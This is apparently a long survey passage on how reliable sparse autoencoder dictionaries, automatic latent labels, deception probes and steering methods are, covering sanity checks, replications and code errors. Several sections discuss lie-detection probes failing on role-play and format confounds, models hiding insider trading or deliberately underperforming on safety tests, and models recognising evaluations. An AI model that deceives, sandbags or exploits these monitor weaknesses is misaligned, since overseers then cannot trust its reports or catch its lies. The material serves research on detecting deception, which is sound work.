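Sometimes a user can't reproduce the right conditions. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, which is easy to copy in a script. Qwen Scope filters out unusually large activations, but its developers didn't specify the cut-off, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

Transcoders carry a similar risk. Version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, a library for tracing how a model's latents affect each other, added support for TopK transcoders. According to its release notes, the weight files should look the same as those for ReLU transcoders, and the user specifies the type and K in a separate settings file. With K = 128, a correct loader keeps only the 128 largest latents. If someone loaded the same file as a ReLU transcoder, every latent with a positive value would stay on, and the mistake couldn't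 be detected from the weights alone. The notes don't report that this has happened.

Some artifacts do pass when people recheck them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reran SAEBench on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents and compared the results with those SAEBench's developers had published. All but one of the measures matched to within 0.012. The exception, which measures how well removing a few latents eliminates a spurious correlation, differed by 0.042, within the normal variation between random seeds. The rerun used SAEBench's own code, so it could not have exposed a bug in that code.

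## Experiments on whether quality scores would expose a broken dictionary

Most people who download a dictionary judge it by its published scores. Several research groups have tested those scores by building dictionaries with a known handicap, or by giving latents the wrong labels, and checking whether the scores fell. These experiments show how well the scores detect defects, but not how many released dictionaries are defective, because both good and bad dictionaries can pass a weak check.

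### How a language model labels a latent and grades the label

Automatic labelling follows the pattern of OpenAI's work on neurons. An explainer model describes what ten or so of a latent's strongest passages have in common, and a scorer model uses the description to predict where the latent fires in test passages. Researchers turn the predictions into a score in several ways, of which OpenAI used simulation and Neuronpedia fuzzing:

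| Method | What the scorer does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token | Correlation with the real activity |
| Detection | Picks out the passages on which the latent fires | How well it separates them from the rest |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates right marks from wrong ones |
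| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept | Whether the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it |

For detection and fuzzing, many papers report the AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The choice of test passages affects all of these scores. A label may fit the passages that activate a latent most strongly but miss its weaker activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore recalculated its scores on randomly chosen passages and concluded that its good results were not due to using the strongest ones. The negative examples are usually random too, which makes the test easy. If a latent fires only on tennis but is labeled "sport", random passages about cooking or tax law won't reveal the mistake.

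*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a latent's label. Selected examples of the latent firing are weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen passages are moderate evidence. Strong evidence requires negative examples that resemble the positive ones, and a label that distinguishes the latent from similar latents. Most published label scores provide only moderate evidence.

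### Dictionaries for models that had learned nothing

If a conversion script left random numbers in place of a model's weights, an SAE trained on that model would describe a network that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a similar situation. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. Some of the random versions replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and another was the model before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

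Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer for the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random models.

A measure of how many different words a latent responds to did separate them. If p_t is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token t, the spread is

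H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A latent that fires on a single word has H = 0, and one that fires equally on eight words has H = 3. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer as the latents became less tied to particular words. In the random models, H was generally lower and did not rise. Their SAEs had mostly found latents for one or a few words, and such latents are easy to label correctly. A high H alone does not prove quality, because H was also consistently high in the control, where there was nothing to find.

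Checking the model's own prediction loss would be a much simpler way to catch the failed conversion, because a model with random weights predicts text terribly with or without an SAE. "Loss recovered" is a ratio that doesn't show this loss, and Heap and colleagues point out that the ratio is meaningless for a random model.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a random network still contains real structure. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so text is sparse before a model touches it. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

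Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which is again a sum of a few directions, now the columns of WD. An SAE that found those columns would be right. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a random two-layer network can make its input look sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect explains their results. The reply is a fair defence of SAEs, but it doesn't rescue the label score. Someone who wants to know whether a "deception" latent reflects anything the model learned can't tell from a score that a random network also achieves.

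### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three handicapped versions. One had a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions stayed random throughout training. Another had a frozen encoder, so chance determined what each latent responded to, although training could still adjust the firing thresholds. In the third, the soft-frozen version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular.)

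These are the results for BatchTopK, an SAE type that keeps the largest values across a whole batch, at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test uses only the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The aim is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged. In the labeling test, GPT-4o-mini gave the soft-frozen version an average score of 0.88 over 200 latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. With the frozen encoder,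 about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

None of the paper's baselines matched trained SAEs on every measure. The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 to the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 to their 0.72 on editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction at the limit of its freedom can be written as

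d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and training can choose any perpendicular u. Such a latent could have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any of the random starts, but a latent can be useful without getting that close. Its good scores are therefore weak evidence that a random dictionary would pass.

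The fully frozen versions are more informative about defects. Probing uses only the values that the encoder computes, so if a faulty conversion scrambled the decoder of a finished SAE, the probing score would not change, but variance explained would collapse. Variance explained also best distinguished trained SAEs from handicapped ones. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs for each SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

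In some of these settings, the editing test could show little difference between trained and handicapped SAEs. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the handicapped ones between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that did nothing would presumably score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other facts but fail to change the target.

### When reconstruction ranks dictionaries correctly

Those 30 comparisons support a common defence of the standard scores, which is that a score can rank dictionaries correctly even if it is useless as a pass mark. Testing this properly requires artificial data, where the true features are known.

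Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. It was therefore impossible to tell from variance explained that the SAEs had missed most of the features, or that the TopK SAE had recovered the most.

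It did better on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with 16,384 features. With K set to 20, the order of the four types by variance explained was the same as their order by how closely their latents matched the true features:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

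With K set to 100, the only change was that JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which were almost tied, swapped places on one measure. Even so, someone who saw only the 0.80 for BatchTopK could not tell how poor the match was.

An incorrect dictionary can get a better reconstruction score than the correct one if L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, and trained an SAE on it with an L0 of 5. The SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

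A small example shows how this can happen. Let A and B be perpendicular features of length 1, and suppose the SAE can use only one latent per token. When both occur, a pure latent for A misses B completely, for a squared error of 1. A latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly, but leaves an error of 0.5 when A occurs alone. If B accompanies A in a share q of cases, the average errors whenever A is present are

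pure latent: q

mixed latent: 0.5 × (1 − q)

The mixed latent does better whenever q is above one third. Features that tend not to occur together cause a similar problem with the sign reversed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

Setting L0 too high also does damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but 23.4% at K = 50.

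To find the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project a batch of activations onto every latent's direction, sort the results, and take the value near the middle. In an accurate dictionary, most latents are unrelated to any given activation, so this value is close to zero. It rises if the latents have absorbed parts of each other. In the toy model, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks peaked near the same point. Probing therefore worked well for comparing SAEs that differed only in L0, though it had failed to distinguish trained from handicapped SAEs in nine of the 30 comparisons.

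Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and even the "big" setting in Gemma Scope 2 is 90–150. These values may well be too low, but the best L0 depends on the model and probably on the layer and dictionary size, so we can't apply a figure of 200 from one model to another. The toy model was also unusually easy. Its 50 features fit into 100 dimensions without packing, and the SAE learned them perfectly once L0 was right. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, three of the four SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested still failed at the correct L0.

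A dictionary with the wrong L0 is closer to a failed method than to a software bug, because its code works as intended. The developers can still fix it by retraining with a different setting.

### Wrong labels on a sound dictionary

The standard scores are better at exposing a table of labels that has slipped by one row. Chen gave latents each other's explanations and scored them again. On ordinary text, the simulation score for Jev, a commercial model, fell from 0.331 to 0.013 over 49 latents, and the score for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Jev's balanced accuracy at detection fell from 0.803 to 0.504 over 50 latents. Anyone who rescored a misaligned table would notice the error at once. But if the stored scores had moved along with the labels, the table would look fine to anyone who didn't rescore it.

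This check depends on the scorer reading the label. Besides the middle-token rule for Bloom's SAE, Chen found ways to outscore language models on other test sets without using the label. In 27 runs on 12 Gemma Scope latents, counting the marked tokens gave a balanced accuracy of 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. OpenAI's neuron data lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five scores 0.227, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4, which did not see that order.

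How far such a shortcut can go depends on how differently the test marks its positive and negative examples. For any rule that reads only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + T)

where T is 0 if the two kinds of example are marked in the same way and 1 if their marks never coincide. Drawing both from the same distribution makes T zero, and the shortcut then does no better than guessing. Chen proved this but did not build such a test set.

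General language models show little sign of exploiting the position of the marks, though Chen had only 16 test items per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. However, Chen also trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages, and a version trained without any explanations scored 83% as high. When Chen shuffled the explanations, the fully trained network kept 31% of its score, compared with 6% for Jev. A scorer like this would give partial credit to labels that belong to other latents.

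One wrong label in an otherwise good table is much harder to spot, because the score of a single latent is so noisy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, published in July 2026, scored about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B. They varied one part of the procedure at a time, using four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each label. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

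ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

An ICC near 1 means that a latent gets about the same score every time. Near 0, its score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next. (Estimates can come out slightly negative.) By their standard, anything under 0.5 is poor. These are the results for Pythia:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
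|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Each run took ten of a latent's 100 strongest passages. For every method except fuzzing, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, although the draw should make no difference. The labels remained similar in meaning, so comparing them between runs would not reveal the problem. Average scores were more stable. For example, mean detection scores for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections.

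Some of this noise may come from the study's set-up. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but its printed prompt calls for one number per passage. If the experiment used that prompt, each score was a correlation over a small number of passages, which would be enough to make it noisy. Chen's 49 latents kept a fairly similar order on two quite different sets of text, so scores like these can be more stable.

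The study mainly concludes that the scoring procedure accounts for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of passages accounts for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. This is good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different procedures. The result doesn't show that the scores miss real differences between SAE types, because nobody knows whether the three types tested differ in quality. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting the ICC, which takes little compute and would show whether a single latent's score is reliable.

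### Latents that stay silent on text that fits

Label scores mostly test whether the passages that activate a latent fit its label. They rarely test whether the latent also activates on other text that fits the label, because random negative passages seldom fit it. The second test often matters more for safety work, since a latent for harmful requests would be a poor detector if it didn't activate on half of them.

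Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using labels. They gave 15 passages on which a latent fires to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten new ones like them, and measured the share that made the latent fire, which they call the latent's sensitivity. They tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

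Each latent was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 probably scored low by chance. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 of the 1,347 would still fire on five or fewer passages. Chance can't explain the 23, because at that sensitivity we would expect fewer than one latent to do that badly.

The new passages do seem to fit. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was 0.24, so label scores are little help in finding insensitive latents. Low sensitivity is another possible reason why deception latents stayed inactive in *The Secret Agenda*.

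Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and dropped 79% of them, either because they fired too rarely to supply 15 examples or because they stopped firing when their own examples were shortened. The results don't cover those latents, which may be worse. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger, while larger dictionaries tend to do better on reconstruction and label scores. Someone choosing by the standard scores would therefore tend to choose the less sensitive dictionary.

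Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied a possible cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs, where latents compete to be among the K that fire on each token. They trained SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of K, then checked whether latents that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase. Among rare latents, which they define as firing on 0.5–5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% at K = 32 to 49.7% at K = 128. Dictionary size had little effect. Over the same range of K, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so the usual quality measure improved while sensitivity got worse.

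A latent's margin, the distance between its value and the cutoff for the top K, did predict the failures. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. With a larger K, values near the cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above the latents closest to displacing them on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

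These SAEs trained on only 10 million tokens, and their "rare" latents fire often compared with those in large dictionaries. In a dictionary with a million latents and an L0 of about 100, the average latent fires on 0.01% of tokens. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rose slightly with L0 in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent has its own threshold and can fire regardless of how many others do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest raising L0 to stop latents from mixing, which may therefore reduce sensitivity in a TopK dictionary but not in a JumpReLU one. Nobody appears to have tested both effects in the same SAEs.

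## Replications of safety claims built on released probes, dictionaries and steering vectors

Defects that quality scores miss matter more because researchers don't often repeat each other's experiments. In 2025 and 2026, a few groups repeated experiments on probes meant to detect lying, latents used as detectors, and steering methods. Many of the results weakened or disappeared under new conditions, usually because of the method rather than a bug.

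### What safety papers take over from others

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They then train a logistic regression to predict from the model's activations which instruction it received. The instructions came from earlier work by Zou and colleagues, and the statements from a 2023 dataset by Azaria and Mitchell. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on transcripts of models hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety tests. An AUC below 0.5 means that a probe tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

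Natarajan and colleagues used the same method to look for better instructions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used related data to study what an outside auditor needs to detect lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues had models play a hidden-role game and relied on dictionaries instead.

| Study | Taken from others | Built by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Probe recipe, factual statements, ten test sets, two open models | 57 new pairs of instructions, 11 sets of facts, 2,000 probes |
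| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* | Labelled transcripts from four open models | A probe for each model |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Gemma Scope, its latent labels, Goodfire's dashboard | The game and the analysis |

Both probe studies trained their own probes rather than downloading released ones. A probe's weights fit only one layer of one model, so people reuse the training method and data instead. An error in the data can therefore affect more studies than an error in the weights. Both studies took transcripts from Liars' Bench, which *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes as 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. A systematic error in the dataset's labels could affect both papers.

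Outsiders can't check a claim in the same way when a laboratory keeps its material private. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder latents did slightly better than ordinary probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, failed to reproduce the advantage on public models. Without access to Anthropic's dataset, they couldn't tell whether it was an exception.

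### Probes that learned the instruction

The standard recipe for training a lie-detection probe labels each example by which of two instructions the model received. The reply is the same under both, so the training data contain no contrast between a lie and an honest answer. When *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested these probes on a model's own replies in a game, they did not rank actual lying consistently. In a control experiment, probes could still distinguish the two instructions even though the inserted replies stated no value that could be true or false. A high AUC on such data is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lies.

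Natarajan and colleagues found that the copied recipe averaged an AUC of 0.689 across their ten test sets. On one set from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie, it scored 0.374. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.626, so the probe had probably picked up something that correlates with honesty in that set. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, which isn't directly comparable with the original 0.96 because the new figure is for a different model, Gemma 2 9B.

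The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC among the 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the MASK score from 0.374 to 0.697. However, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instruction for each test set after seeing the results, so 0.697 is optimistic. When they used held-out examples to choose one probe for all ten sets, the average rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

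von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt eight published probes and tested them on role-play. Three models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, which gave 8,916 replies after filtering. In the first test, each reply followed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that had produced it. Most probes did well, but a probe could have passed by recognising the prompt, because every false reply followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's. The researchers then placed both replies after the character's prompt. These are some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

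| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or deceptive instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney, which asks the model "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Zou, honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Cundy, paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

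Cundy's probe hardly changed. Its training data pairs a true and a false reply to the same prompt, so the probe could not have learned to rely on the prompt. This supports the explanation that the other probes had learned to rely on it.

The compliance test checks whether a probe confuses telling the truth with following instructions. A model has to add two numbers and give the answer in square brackets. One reply gives the correct sum in round brackets, and the other gives a wrong sum in square brackets. Seven of the eight older probes scored below 0.5, which means they usually rated the wrong sum as more truthful. The eighth ranked replies the wrong way round on two of the other four tests.

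The fall from 0.862 to 0.438 overstates the effect of the prompt alone. After a character's prompt, the true reply is both less likely and less obedient than the false one, so two other cues point the wrong way. A test in which all three cues were neutral might give a result between those two scores. The new probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising because its training data includes cases in which obeying means answering wrongly. Its 0.976 on role-play is more impressive because that data included no role-play. Some confounds probably remain, though. With Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe was nearly perfect on compliance and the other two confound tests but scored 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt.

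Researchers also disagree about what a lie detector should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an assistant, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. Natarajan and colleagues treat alarms on harmless role-play as a fault. A probe that doesn't flag a model playing a flat-earther would fail by the first standard and pass by the second. Some of these failures therefore depend partly on how a lie is defined, but the failure on bracketed sums doesn't.

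For monitoring, the share of lies caught at a low false-alarm rate is more relevant than the AUC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on unfamiliar data and found AUCs of 0.57–0.72. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest replies, the probes caught 1.8–7.5% of deceptive ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 replies were lies, such a monitor would flag 990 honest replies and 18 to 75 lies.

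### Probes for noticing a test

A safety test can mislead if the model behaves better when it recognises it is being tested. Several groups have looked for this "evaluation awareness" by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether these probes respond to a question's format. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions, and no chat messages, as tests. When a language model rewrote chat messages as exam questions, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests.

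Prompt length did not cause this. The benchmark questions originally had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113, but Devbunova matched the lengths before training. Devbunova also found that the rewriting model had filled in answers in some of the rewritten prompts. Cleaning the data strengthened the conclusion, because the probe had previously classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

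Devbunova then trained a probe on both contexts in both formats, and the error on rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2%. This is weaker evidence that the probe had learned to recognise evaluations, because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections and it may have learned to recognise those instead. The result may also not apply to larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that models rely less on format and more on context as they grow.

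Two earlier studies disagree about whether evaluation awareness rises with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does, while Manek reported a relationship of the opposite sign in 2026. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the choice of wording alone can produce either result. Both studies compute a direction from prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't, and score each model by

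score = max over layers of |AUC − 0.5|

Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tested all 36 combinations on identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each combination gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test items, and both signs also appeared in two other model families.

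The scores may be a poor measure of awareness. A classifier that only counted words in the prompts separated tests from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.993. Taking the maximum over layers also raises the score of any direction, even a meaningless one. To measure this effect, Noël randomly swapped the two sides of each training pair, which removes the information about testing but keeps the rest of the calculation. For four of Manek's models, the resulting directions averaged 70–116% of the published scores. Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better, with the correlation with size falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 when Noël subtracted the boost from choosing the best layer. However, Noël could not run the stricter pair-swapping check on their models.

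Noël also found a probable software fault. Two of the score files released with these studies swap the positions of layers and test items relative to the other files, and their layer counts don't match the models they name. The files reproduce the published figure only if the swap is left uncorrected, and whether the relationship with size is positive or negative depends on which version is right. Noël contacted the researchers and took no position on which version they had intended.

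Missing documentation causes a similar problem. Manek's notebook contains two prompt formats but no record of which one produced the published scores. The score for the smallest Qwen2.5 model is about two standard deviations above that of a meaningless direction under one format, but barely above it under the other.

### Data and code errors that researchers found in their own work

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports two faults in its own code. The paper studies automatic fact-checkers, which split a passage into separate claims, and tests whether a probe can detect when the model has replaced a claim with its own belief. The training examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. One fault was that the code split the examples at random, so one member of a pair could be in the training set and the other in the test set. Such leakage usually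 inflates accuracy, but here it lowered accuracy at one layer to 24%, because the most similar training example always had the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together gave 56%.

The other fault affected Mistral 7B. The tokenizer added a second start-of-text token after the chat template had already added one. Before the fix, the probe's AUC was 0.534, close to chance; it changed afterward.

Yen withdrew two claims from an earlier run, that the probe had an AUC of 0.397 on Mistral and that it needed a minimum model size to work. The duplicate token doesn't fully explain either withdrawal. A new run with the duplicate still in place gave 0.534 instead of 0.397, and the minimum size depended on results from a single, unreliably chosen layer. The intermediate files from the first run are lost, so the cause will probably stay unknown. The AUCs were also hard to interpret, because at the last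 layer of Qwen2.5 7B the scores of most random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 on one of the main comparisons.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar correction. One analysis had mistakenly matched records from different experimental conditions. After rerunning it with the right records, the researchers retracted one interpretation and kept their main result.

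In a third example, *Rift* (2026) reports that a model's activations spread over more directions when it lies, but the lie prompts were longer, which increases the spread by itself. When the researchers padded the honest prompts with a repeated filler word to match the lengths, the ratio of the two spreads fell from 1.49 to 1.33, and the AUC stayed at 1.000. The test used only 20 facts and one small model. The padding also matched the length of the role-play instruction in the lie prompts but not its variety, so the instruction may still explain some of the gap.

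Scattered labelling errors probably do less harm than any of these. *Telling FIBS* (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, filtered the labels with a language model, and estimated that 0.74% of them were still wrong. If a share e of labels is wrong at random in both classes, then

measured AUC = e + (1 − 2e) × true AUC

A perfect detector tested on labels like these would score 0.993, but it would score only 0.75 if a quarter of the labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, may have that many errors. At least two of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. The models may also have made mistakes, and in an earlier check native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

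Dataset errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. Kantamneni and colleagues examined another dataset, meant to test whether a probe can recognise AI-written text. Its AI texts more often ended with a full stop and its human texts with a space. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation scored an AUC of 0.82 on this dataset.

### Dictionaries against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page, to test whether SAE latents make better probes than raw activations. They used Gemma Scope with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations.

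With so many dictionaries available, one of them will beat the ordinary methods on almost any task by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. With plenty of training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the test scores slightly worse on average. SAE probes gave no overall advantage when training data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes also did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

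A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after they were translated into French, where it did not fire on the phrase at all. It fired on the English phrase as expected, so the dictionary was working and the failure was a problem with the method, not a loading error.

The comparison with Anthropic's result depended on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when the SAE probes used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, SAE probes won 8.7% of the time. Probing is only one use of a dictionary, and the researchers don't rule out that SAEs help with others.

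Safety-related latents can also fail on new kinds of text. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite Kissane and colleagues' finding that a refusal feature identified using chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how many of the 20 most active latents stay in the top 20 after a paraphrase. For a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, replacing one word with a synonym left about 17 or 18 on average across layers, and a full rewording left about 14. For a GPT-2 dictionary, a full rewording left only about five.

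The headline reductions of 73% and 95% come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 dictionary, so they aren't typical. Some of the change may also come from the model itself, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Even so, an auditor who reads only the top latents could miss a dangerous request if someone rewords it.

### Steering on more models

The clearest case of a software fault changing a published result comes from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They studied DoLa, a method for making models more truthful. DoLa compares the model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has grown in between. Each possible next word gets the score

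F = log(final probability / earlier probability)

Softmax should then turn these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The original evaluation left this step out and treated F as a log-probability, so an answer's score depended partly on its length. Suppose the missing correction is −2 per word. A five-word answer with a total F of 4 should score 4 − 10 = −6, and a ten-word answer with a total F of 5 should score 5 − 20 = −15. Without the correction, the longer answer incorrectly ranks higher.

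On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 7B's published score on one measure was 0.64 with DoLa and 0.41 without it. Da Silva and colleagues got 0.52 with DoLa using the correct calculation, so the gain fell from 0.23 to 0.11. They also searched over DoLa's settings, so the missing step may not account for the whole difference. On the measure that only checks the model's top choice, the published score and theirs were both 0.32.

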